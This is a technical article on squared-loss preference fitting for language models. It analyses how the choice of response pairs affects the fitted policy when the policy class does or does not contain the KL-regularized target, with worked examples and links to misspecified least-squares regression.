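# How the choice of response pairs changes squared-loss preference fitting when the policy class is limited

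## Fitting log-probability ratios to reward differences

Squared-loss preference fitting trains a language model by regression. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, collects pairs of answers to the same question, scores every answer, and adjusts the model until the changes in its probabilities match the differences in score. The method is used in preference optimization, a late stage of training that makes a model more helpful or less harmful. The best-known technique at that stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model generates answers, a second model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Squared-loss fitting aims at the same optimum by solving a least-squares problem.

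A prompt $x$ is the text the model receives, and a response $y$ is the whole text it returns. A policy $\pi$ gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, $\pi(y\mid x)$. A language model is a policy because it gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and the product of the token probabilities in a response is the probability of that response. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of a response. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) allows the reward to be a fixed metric, such as a summary's overlap with one that a person wrote, or the output of a model trained on human judgements.

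The last component is the reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, a fixed model, usually the one from which training starts. Training penalizes the policy's distance from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the penalty as a way to prevent this.

### The return and the policy that maximizes it

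The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)} .$$

This quantity is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under $\pi$ than under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $\pi$ can produce a response to which the reference gives zero probability.

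The KL-regularized return is the expected reward minus this penalty,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the regularization. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference.

If $\pi$ may be any distribution whatever, the maximizer has a closed form. Fix one prompt, write the return as a single sum, and move the reward inside the logarithm:

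$$J_x(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} .$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives the tilted target:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad J_x(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

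The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the same proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and note that it is older than their paper.

An example with two responses shows the trade-off. Suppose the reference produces A and B half the time each, their rewards are 2 and 1, and $\beta=1$. The target multiplies A's probability by $e^2$ and B's by $e^1$, then rescales, which puts A at 73.1% and B at 26.9%. Its expected reward is 1.731 and its penalty is 0.111, for a return of 1.620. Staying at the reference gives a return of 1.5, with no penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 2 but has a penalty of $\log 2\approx 0.693$, so its return is 1.307, the lowest of the three.

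### From the target to a loss on pairs

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. Taking logarithms of the target isolates the difficulty:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The quantity $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ is the log-probability ratio: how far a policy has raised or lowered a response relative to the reference. At the target, $\beta$ times this ratio equals the reward up to a constant, and the constant depends on the prompt alone, since the sum in $Z(x)$ has already run over every $y$. Write the same equation for a second response $y'$ to the same prompt, subtract, and the constant disappears:

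$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-r(x,y').$$

In the two-response case, the log-probability ratios at the target are 0.380 for A and −0.620 for B. Their difference is 1, which equals the difference in reward.

Everything in the last equation is now cheap to compute once $\pi_\theta$ replaces $\pi^*$, and the squared gap between its two sides measures how badly $\pi_\theta$ violates it. Averaged over prompts and pairs, that is the pairwise squared loss:

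$$L_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,(y,y')\sim\mu}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2 .$$

Here $\mu$ is the pair-sampling distribution, the source of the two responses in each training pair.

Fitting a single pair of responses determines only the difference between their log-probability ratios. Suppose a prompt has many possible responses, $\beta=1$, and two of the responses have rewards of 2 and 1. Partway through training, their log-probability ratios are 0.3 and 0.1, so both are more likely than under the reference (by 35% and 11%) and some other responses are less likely. The ratios differ by 0.2 and the rewards differ by 1, so the loss on this pair is $(0.2-1)^2=0.64$. Training can remove the error by moving the ratios to 1.1 and 0.1, to 0.3 and −0.7, or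 to any other values where the first is 1 higher than the second. The other pairs at the same prompt, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, determine the ratios themselves.

Squaring the difference between the two sides of the derived equation is one of several ways to penalize a mismatch. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of distance as a design decision. The options include the squared distance and a KL divergence between two implied preference probabilities.

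### Where the loss comes from

The plain reward-difference form comes from REBEL (REgression to RElative REward Based RL), a 2024 algorithm. Gao and colleagues start with a squared error for a single response, then pair responses to eliminate $Z(x)$ from it. In each round $t$, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and the other from a base distribution (an offline dataset, or $\pi_t$ again). It then obtains $\pi_{t+1}$ by fitting the loss above with $\pi_{\rm ref}=\pi_t$ and $\beta=1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

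Re-anchoring the reference to the latest policy after each round compounds the reward's effect. If every fit is exact and the reward stays the same, the policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(T\eta r)$. In the two-response case with $\eta=1$, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 73% after the first round.

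Mao and colleagues had published a closely related method, called Value-based Calibration (VCB), in February 2024. It keeps the reference at the starting model and divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the rewards at that prompt. Gao and colleagues object to the fixed reference, arguing that repeated updates can oscillate around the starting policy, which makes convergence hard to prove. This objection concerns only the analysis of repeated updates, because a single fit to a fixed target has a well-defined optimum whether or not the reference stays at the starting model.

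Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues first posted in October 2023, is an older related method that also uses a squared loss. Its labels come from a rater who sees two responses and picks one. For each pair, IPO fits $\beta$ times the difference of log-probability ratios, winner minus loser, to the constant ½, however clear-cut the win. For the pair above, with the first response as the winner, the loss is $(0.2-0.5)^2=0.09$, up to a constant factor. If the rewards were 10 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the IPO loss would still be 0.09, while the reward-difference loss would rise from 0.64 to 77.44.

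Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a flaw in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier 2023 method that applies a logistic loss to the same differences of log-probability ratios. If one of two responses wins every comparison, DPO drives the loser's probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO prevents this by fitting the difference to a finite target.

### Reference, sampler and label

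Three parts of the loss are easy to confuse, especially because one model often provides two of them: the reference policy in the denominator of the ratio, the distribution that supplies the pairs, and the reward that supplies the labels. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) deliberately combines the first two in its method, KLPO, which uses whichever version of the model generated the data as the reference.

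| Method | Reference policy | Source of the responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | current policy, renewed each round | current policy and a base distribution | difference in reward |
| VCB | starting model | starting model | difference in reward, divided by its spread at the prompt |
| IPO | fixed model | a behaviour policy, free to differ from the reference | rater's choice |
| KLPO, whole-response form | policy that generated the data | the same policy | reward |

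In the two-response case, the target puts A at 73% when the reference is even and the reward gap is 1. If the reference instead produces A 90% of the time and the rewards stay the same, the target probability of A rises to 96%. If the reference stays even and the reward gap doubles to 2, it rises to 88%. VCB's division by the standard deviation also rescales the reward gap, which amounts to using a separate $\beta$ for each prompt and therefore changes the target.

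Two independent draws from a sampler that favours neither response give one A and one B half of the time. If the sampler instead produces A 90% of the time, they do so in only 18% of cases. The remaining pairs contain the same response twice and contribute nothing to the loss, whatever the policy. Changing only the sampler in this way therefore shrinks the average loss, but the loss still reaches zero when the policy gives A a probability of 73%. With a fixed reference and a fixed reward, the pair-sampling distribution changes where the loss measures the error but does not change the target.

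IPO is an exception because its labels depend on its sampler. In place of the reward, it uses the probability that a response beats a random draw from $\mu$. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 80%, and C to A 60%. A wins 60% of the time against an even mix of the three responses, and B wins 47%, counting a response against itself as a tie. If the mix is instead 80% C and 10% each of A and B, A wins 46% and B wins 70%. Changing the sampler therefore reverses the order of A and B, and with it the target, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Results about samplers for reward-difference losses may therefore not hold for preference labels.

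(The letter $\mu$ is no guide across papers. Azar and colleagues use it for the source of both responses, Gao and colleagues for the source of the second response only, and Zhang for the reference.)

### Realizable and misspecified

The derivation of $\pi^*$ let the policy be any distribution. Training searches a smaller set, the policy class, made up of the policies that some setting of the weights $\theta$ can produce. A target is realizable if the class contains it, and a fit is misspecified if no policy in the class matches its target.

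Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use a small class that can illustrate both. There are three responses A, B and C, the reference is uniform, and a single number $\theta$ sets the probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta}:e^{-\theta}:1$. Whatever this class does to A relative to C, it must do the reverse to B. Take $\beta=1$:

- Rewards of 1, −1 and 0 give a realizable target, because $\theta=1$ matches it exactly.
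- Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 give a misspecified fit, because A against C needs $\theta=1$ while B against C needs $\theta=-2$.

The target exists whether or not the learner's policy class contains it. Likewise, in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), the true reward defines the optimal policy, and misspecification is a property of the class the learner searches.

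Gopalan and colleagues regard misspecification as normal for language models. A model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it can exactly match only a small fraction of all possible rewards. Gao and colleagues expect large neural networks to be flexible enough to fit reward differences with small error. The two positions are compatible because the parameter count shows that an exact match is unlikely but doesn't determine how large the mismatch will be.

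When the target is realizable, any pair-sampling distribution with enough coverage leads to the same optimum. When the fit is misspecified, some error remains at every setting of the weights, and the choice of pairs determines where that error falls. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. A dataset made up almost entirely of A–C pairs puts $\theta$ near 1 and makes A the most likely response, while one made up of B–C pairs puts $\theta$ near −2 and makes B the most likely, even though the model, the reference and the rewards are the same.

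## When the policy class contains the target

The pairwise squared loss becomes simpler once it is written in terms of the residual, the error of the fit at one response:

$$f_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)} .$$

The residual is positive where the policy gives a response more probability than the tilted target does, and negative where it gives less. The target already matches every difference in reward, so what the loss squares is the difference between the residuals of the two responses:

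$$L_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,(y,y')\sim\mu}\big(f_\theta(x,y)-f_\theta(x,y')\big)^2 .$$

The reward and the reference now enter only through $\pi^*$, and the pair-sampling distribution only through the average.

### The loss as a variance

Fix one prompt and suppose that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, also written $\mu$. Let $m$ be the mean of $f_\theta$ under $\mu$, and write $f$ and $f'$ for the residuals of the two responses. Then

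$$(f-f')^2=(f-m)^2+(f'-m)^2-2(f-m)(f'-m).$$

Each of the first two terms averages to the variance of the residual. The last averages to zero, because the draws are independent and each factor has mean zero. Hence

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big(f_\theta(y)-f_\theta(y')\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(f_\theta).$$

Zhang derives the same variance from single responses by fitting $\beta$ times each log-probability ratio to $r-c$, where $c$ is a free constant for each prompt that replaces the unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$. For any $c$, the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between $c$ and its best value, so at the best $c$ only the variance remains. Fitting one free constant per prompt is therefore the same regression as comparing independent pairs, up to a factor of 2.

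The identity also holds inside a batch. Take $G$ responses to one prompt and let $h_i$ be the reward of response $i$ minus $\beta$ times its log-probability ratio. Then

$$\frac1G\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2=\frac1{2G^2}\sum_{i,j}(h_i-h_j)^2 ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the group mean. If four responses have $h$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 5, the squared deviations from the mean sum to 10 and the six squared differences sum to 40, which is $G$ times as much. A developer who has several responses per prompt can therefore skip the pairs and subtract the group mean, at a cost that grows with $G$ instead of $G^2$. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use the same shortcut for training reward models. For independent draws, the batch value averages $(G-1)/G$ of the true variance, because the double sum includes each response paired with itself. This factor does not move the minimum, except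 that a group of one gives zero loss at every policy and so teaches nothing.

### Why the sampler drops out

If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, some setting of the weights makes the residual zero at every response, so the loss at those weights is zero for any $\mu$. The loss is a mean of squares and cannot be negative, so every minimizer must have zero loss.

The residual of such a minimizer has zero variance, so it equals some constant $c$ at every response that $\mu$ can produce. If $\mu$ can produce every response, then $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi^*(y\mid x)\,e^{c/\beta}$ for all $y$. Both policies sum to one over the responses, so $e^{c/\beta}=1$, which gives $c=0$ and $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$.

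The proof requires $\mu(y)$ to be positive but doesn't depend on its size. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, with weights set by the sampler. If every error is zero, the loss is zero under any positive weights. The weights matter when reducing the error in one place increases it elsewhere, and an exact fit involves no such tradeoff.

The one-parameter class of three responses shows this. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0 its target sits at $\theta=1$, and for independent pairs the loss is a parabola in $\theta$:

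| Sampler's probabilities for A, B, C | Pairwise squared loss | Minimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $1.33\,(\theta-1)^2$ | $\theta=1$ |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | $0.82\,(\theta-1)^2$ | $\theta=1$ |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | $0.098\,(\theta-1)^2$ | $\theta=1$ |

The last parabola is almost flat, which does matter for statistical error and training speed.

Fixed positive weights on the responses have the same effect as changing the sampler. Zhang considers dividing each squared residual by the response's length, so that a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token response with the same residual. This leaves the optimum unchanged. Dividing the log-probability ratio by the length inside the square, however, changes the equation the policy must satisfy, and therefore the target.

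Fisch, Zayats and colleagues proved this result for exactly this pairwise loss before Zhang's September 2026 preprint. Their paper, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), uses the loss to transfer a reward model's scores into a policy. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) has a logistic counterpart. When the loss compares preference probabilities, any sampler that gives every pair positive probability leads to the same scores up to a constant. Zhang's treatment is broader because it covers weights and selected data. Zhang acknowledges using language models to help with the proofs, but this one is short enough to check by hand.

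### Which comparisons determine the policy

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) fits an equation that gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, in terms of $\pi^*$ and the reference. The paper correctly notes that this equation "does not depend on the distribution of" the two responses, so $\pi^*$ solves it for any pair. But other policies may also solve it for the pairs in the data, and the remark does not establish what the fit does when no policy in the class solves it. Liu and colleagues still recommend sampling pairs from an estimate of $\pi^*$.

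For a class that places no restriction on the policy beyond positive probabilities, exact minimization with unlimited data returns $\pi^*$ under these conditions:

- The reward is finite and deterministic, and the reference gives every response positive probability, so that the target's log-probability ratios are finite.
- The reference, the reward and $\beta$ stay the same when the sampler changes.
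- At every prompt, the comparisons connect all possible responses.

The last condition concerns a graph in which each response is a vertex and an edge joins any two responses that $\mu$ pairs with positive probability. At zero loss, the residual is equal at both ends of every edge, so it is constant on each connected component. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same decomposition, in which reward differences on the compared pairs determine the reward up to one constant per component. Normalization gives one equation per prompt, which determines the constant if the graph is connected and leaves $k-1$ constants free if it has $k$ components.

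Suppose there are four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 2, a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, and the data compare only 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Both reward gaps equal 1, so zero loss requires a 73.1% to 26.9% split inside each group. The split of probability between the groups remains free:

| Policy | Mass on {1,2} | Mass on {3,4} | Loss | KL-regularized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted target | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0 | 2.054 |
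| Even split between groups | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.620 |
| Most mass on the worse group | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.452 |
| Untrained reference | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1.500 |

The third policy fits every comparison perfectly but has a lower return than the model before training. The optimizer determines which zero-loss policy training reaches. If each response has its own logit (unnormalized log-probability) and training starts from the reference, gradient descent raises one logit in each pair and lowers the other by the same amount, so it ends at the even split.

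One bridging comparison, such as 2 with 3, removes this freedom, even if the sampler rarely produces it. With finite data, the strength of the links also matters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data* (2026) reports experiments in which choosing comparisons to strengthen the links improved accuracy only when reward gaps were large.

Fisch and colleagues assume that every pair of responses has positive probability. This is sufficient, but the proof only needs enough pairs to link all the responses through chains of pairs. Four responses form six pairs, for example, but three well-chosen pairs connect them. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same sampler, the possible pairs connect every response the sampler can produce. Sampled responses can split into unconnected groups only when the two responses in a pair depend on each other,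 as in a fixed dataset of ready-made pairs.

A response that the sampler never produces is not connected to any other response in the graph, so the loss does not constrain its probability. Fisch and colleagues show that if no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter, DPO's optima include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data. The squared loss keeps the ratio within each pair finite but still allows such policies. For a reward gap of 1 with $\beta=1$, a policy fits exactly even if it makes the better response about 150 times rarer than the reference does and the worse one about 400 times rarer.

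Language models satisfy the support condition in theory, since ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, but common sampling settings violate it. Liu and colleagues generate candidates with top-k sampling at $k=40$, which discards all but the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so any response that contains a discarded token has probability zero under the sampler. Also, no finite dataset comes close to covering every response.

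Restricting the class allows a fit to the sampled responses to determine the policy on the others. When the class is limited and contains the target, a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two different policies in the class agree on every compared difference. In the one-parameter class above, comparisons of A with C alone give $\theta=1$, which also determines the probability of B, even though B was never compared. This inference depends on the assumption that the class contains the target. If B's reward were 2, as in the misspecified case, the same comparisons would still give zero loss, but the fit would be wrong at B.

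Some methods that reuse old data do not meet the condition that the reference stay fixed. In Zhang's KLPO, the sampler is also the reference, so each saved version of the model has its own target, and two versions with full support share a target only if they are identical. In the two-response case, the references that produce A 50% and 90% of the time had targets that produce A 73% and 96% of the time, respectively. If each version supplies an equal number of independent pairs and serves as the reference for its own pairs, the best-fitting policy produces A 83% of the time. Changing the proportion of pairs from each version changes the best fit, even if the policy class is unlimited.

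### Choosing pairs by their reward

Developers often select pairs by score, such as by generating eight responses and keeping the best and the worst. If the reward is deterministic, this selection only changes $\mu$. Every remaining pair still has the correct label, so $\pi^*$ still gives zero loss, and it is still the only policy that does so if the remaining pairs connect all the responses. In the four-response example, keeping only pairs with a reward gap of at least 2 leaves {1,3}, {2,3} and {2,4}, which connect all four responses. Raising the threshold to 3 leaves only {2,3}, so the loss no longer constrains the probabilities of responses 1 and 4.

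The pairwise form has an advantage here over methods that estimate $Z(x)$, because the constant cancels in the difference between two responses. As Zhang notes, an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over selected responses estimates the wrong constant unless importance weights correct it. In the two-response case with the even reference, the correct value of $\log Z$ is 1.620, but if selection leaves a sample that is 90% A, the uncorrected estimate is 1.935. Fitting single responses with that estimate would require probabilities of 53% for A and 20% for B, which no policy can match because they do not sum to one.

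A squared loss fits the average label for each pair, so noise in the scores doesn't change the optimum as long as it averages to zero for every pair that enters the loss. Lee and colleagues assume the noise has mean zero given the prompts and the sampled responses, and they don't analyze strategies for selecting pairs. Selecting pairs by their noisy scores and then regressing on those same scores breaks the assumption, because the selected pairs are disproportionately those whose noise made them more likely to be selected.

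In a simple example, A has a true reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, $\beta=1$, and each scoring adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance. The label is the scored gap between A and B, which is 3 in a quarter of cases, 1 in half and −1 in the remaining quarter. The average label is 1, so a fit to all the pairs gives A a probability of 73%. If we keep only the pairs whose scores differ by at least 2, every remaining label is 3 and the fit gives A a probability of 95%. More data from the same procedure would not correct this. Scoring the remaining pairs again, with independent noise, would bring the average label back to 1.

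A learned reward model is deterministic in this sense if it always gives the same text the same score, even if its scores are inaccurate. Its errors are already part of $r$, and therefore of the target, so selecting pairs by its scores adds no further bias. This holds only once the reward model is fixed. In one experiment, Fisch and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs of summaries so that the longer summary won a chosen share of the comparisons, from 20% to 80%. They trained a separate reward model on each selection, then fitted a policy to that model. In this setup, changing the selection can change the reward and therefore $\pi^*$.

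## When the policy class lacks the target

When no policy in the class matches $\pi^*$, fitting finds the closest one, and the sampler that chooses the response pairs determines how distance is measured.

Write $g_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\rm ref})$ for the quantity that Gopalan and colleagues call the policy's implicit reward, the reward for which that policy would be exactly right. The residual is $g_\theta-r$ plus a constant for the prompt, so for independent pairs

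$$\tfrac12 L_\mu(\theta)=\mathrm{Var}_\mu(g_\theta-r).$$

This is a squared distance between two reward functions that ignores any constant shift and weights the error at each response by the response's probability under $\mu$. The implicit rewards that the class can express form a surface in the space of all reward functions, and training projects $r$ onto the nearest point of that surface. If $r$ lies on the surface, the nearest point is $r$ itself under any weighting. Otherwise, a new sampler changes the weights and generally moves the nearest point.

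### The formula for log-linear policies

A log-linear class allows an exact solution. Its policies are proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed vector of features of the response, such as its length. For one prompt, $g_\theta$ equals $\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi$ up to a constant, so

$$\tfrac12L_\mu(\theta)=\beta^2\,\theta^\top\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi)\,\theta-2\beta\,\theta^\top\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi,r)+\mathrm{Var}_\mu(r).$$

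This is quadratic in $\theta$. Setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\beta\,\theta_\mu=\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi,r),$$

which is the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression of reward on features, with an intercept, over responses drawn from $\mu$. The inverse exists only if the sampled responses vary in every direction of feature space. If all of them have the same length, the data say nothing about the coefficient on length. (When the two responses in a pair depend on each other, the averages of $(\phi-\phi')(\phi-\phi')^\top$ and $(\phi-\phi')(r-r')$ over pairs replace the two covariances.)

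Now split the reward into a part that the class can represent and a remainder, $r=w\cdot\phi+c+h$. Substituting this gives

$$\beta\,\theta_\mu=w+\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi,h).$$

The sampler appears only in the last term, so two samplers produce the same policy exactly when that term, including the inverse covariance, is the same for both. The choice of split doesn't affect this test, because moving a multiple of $\phi$ from $h$ into $w$ changes the term by the same amount for every sampler. If $w$ is the fit under the first sampler, then $h$ is uncorrelated with the features under that sampler, and the second sampler produces the same policy if and only if $h$ is uncorrelated with the features under it too.

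In this example, five responses have lengths of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words and rewards of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. The reference is uniform, $\beta=1$, and the only feature, $\phi$, is length in hundreds of words. A policy in this class can give more probability to longer responses or to shorter ones, but it cannot give the most probability to those of middle length. The reward equals $6\phi-5-\phi^2$, so we can take $w=6$ and $h=-\phi^2$.

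| Sampler's probabilities, shortest to longest | $\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\phi)$ | $\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi,h)$ | Scaled term | $\theta_\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2.0 | −12.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 1.2 | −7.2 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.0 | −11.0 | −5.5 | 0.5 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 60% | 2.0 | −13.0 | −6.5 | −0.5 |

The first two samplers have quite different covariances with $h$ but agree after scaling. Both leave the policy at the reference, which is the best policy in this class, with a KL-regularized return of 2. The sampler that mostly draws the shortest answer leads to $\theta=0.5$, where the policy gives the longest answer a probability of 43% even though its reward is zero, and the return falls to 1.48.

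This happens because, for a single feature, the formula is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of responses, with each pair weighted by its frequency times its squared difference in length. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proposes pairwise slopes for interpreting a regression whose model is wrong. Here the slope is 3 between the two shortest answers, 0 between the shortest and the longest, and −3 between the two longest. If the sampler produces mostly 100-word answers, the longer answer is better or equal in most comparisons, and the fitted policy extends that trend past the point where it reverses.

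Every sampler in the table gives each response a probability of at least 10%. That coverage was more than enough when the class contained the target, but it isn't enough here. Gopalan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for DPO.

### Nonlinear classes

For a general class, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_\mu=4\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(f_\theta,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big),$$

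because the score, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, is the only part of the residual that changes with the weights. At an optimum in the interior of the class, the residual is therefore uncorrelated with the score under $\mu$. No small change of the weights can then reduce the error on average over the sampled responses, though a large error may remain at any one of them. In the log-linear class the score is $\phi$ minus its mean under the policy. The mean drops out of the covariance, which leaves the formula above.

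Zhang derives the corresponding gradient for single responses with a known normalizer. It is the residual times the score, averaged over whatever distribution supplies the data. Both gradients treat $\mu$ as fixed, even if its samples come from an earlier copy of the policy. Zhang also notes that the squared fit and the KL-regularized return can have different optima in a restricted class, since the squared fit minimizes a mean squared log ratio and maximizing the return minimizes the reverse KL.

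The condition is weaker than the log-linear formula in that several points on a curved surface can satisfy it, each locally nearest to $r$. A small change in the sampler can switch the global minimum from one of these points to another, so the policy may change abruptly.

A smooth policy class behaves almost like a log-linear one close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues expand the implicit reward around the reference weights $\theta_0$ and obtain $\beta\,(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}$, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$ if the derivatives are bounded. The log-linear formula then applies approximately, with $\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}$ as the feature vector. This approximation is accurate when $\beta$ is large and training moves the policy only a little, but it may be poor when $\beta$ is small.

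### Prompts as weights

So far there has been one prompt. A language model uses the same weights for all its prompts, and fitting one prompt can spoil another. In the log-linear class, the optimum for many prompts is

$$\beta\,\theta_\mu=\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu(\cdot\mid x)}(\phi)\Big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu(\cdot\mid x)}(\phi,r).$$

Suppose the reward rises by 2 for every extra hundred words on a prompt that asks for an essay, and falls by 1 on a prompt that asks for a quick fact. The policy class contains the target for either prompt alone but not for both together, because it has only one coefficient on length. If the prompts are equally common and the sampled lengths vary equally on both, $\beta\theta=0.5$ and the policy lengthens its answers to both. If 80% of the training prompts instead ask for quick facts, $\beta\theta=-0.4$ and the policy shortens both.

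The response sampler also affects this balance. If the prompts are equally common, doubling the standard deviation of length among the essay responses quadruples the essay prompt's weight and raises $\beta\theta$ to 1.4. A prompt whose sampled responses all have the same length has no weight, however often it appears. If the features included the type of prompt, each prompt could have its own coefficient and the conflict would disappear.

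### The same result in statistics

Statisticians knew this long before language models were fitted to preferences. Buja and colleagues define the slopes of a linear regression as those of the best linear approximation to the true mean, whatever its shape. Their formula, $E[XX^\top]^{-1}E[XY]$, matches the log-linear formula when $X$ includes an intercept and $Y$ is the reward. The part of the mean that the line misses is uncorrelated with the regressors by construction, as $h$ was above under the sampler used for the fit, but it generally becomes correlated with them when their distribution changes. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates this with two regressor distributions, which give the same best line when the mean is straight but different lines when it is curved.

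*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence. For log-linear policies, that definition agrees with the one used here unless all responses have the same features. Suppose that every sampler with full support gave the same fit. Then the leftover $h$ would be uncorrelated with the features under all of them, including samplers that almost always draw one of two chosen responses. This forces $h$ to be equal at any two responses with different features, and therefore constant everywhere. So if a fit is misspecified, some pair of samplers must give different fits, although a particular pair, like the first two in the table, may give the same one.

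Much of this literature starts with Halbert White. Buja and colleagues credit him with proving, in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980), that the "sandwich" estimator of standard errors remains valid in large samples even when the true mean isn't linear. This estimator uses the squared residuals instead of assuming that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The usual formula can give standard errors that are too large or too small.

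Standard errors matter here even if every reward is exact. Buja and colleagues show that when the model is wrong, random regressors alone make the estimated slope vary from one dataset to the next. In the five-response case, a dataset containing only the two shortest answers gives $\theta=3$, and one containing only the two longest gives $\theta=-3$. If the reward were linear in length, any pair of different lengths would give the right slope. With more data, the estimate converges to $\theta_\mu$, so this variation disappears but the dependence on $\mu$ remains.

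Reweighting can correct for a poor choice of sampler if the developer knows which distribution the policy should be judged on. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considers a model fitted to inputs from one distribution and judged on inputs from another. If the model is misspecified, the best weight in large samples is the density of the second distribution divided by that of the first, whereas equal weights are best for a correctly specified model. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between the two, and Shimodaira selects them with an information criterion.

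For the sampler that draws the shortest answer 60% of the time, the density ratio for an even distribution is 1/3 for that answer and 2 for each of the others. Weighting each pair by the product of its two ratios returns the fit to $\theta=0$. But the rare pairs now count six times as much as the common ones, so noise in their labels matters more.

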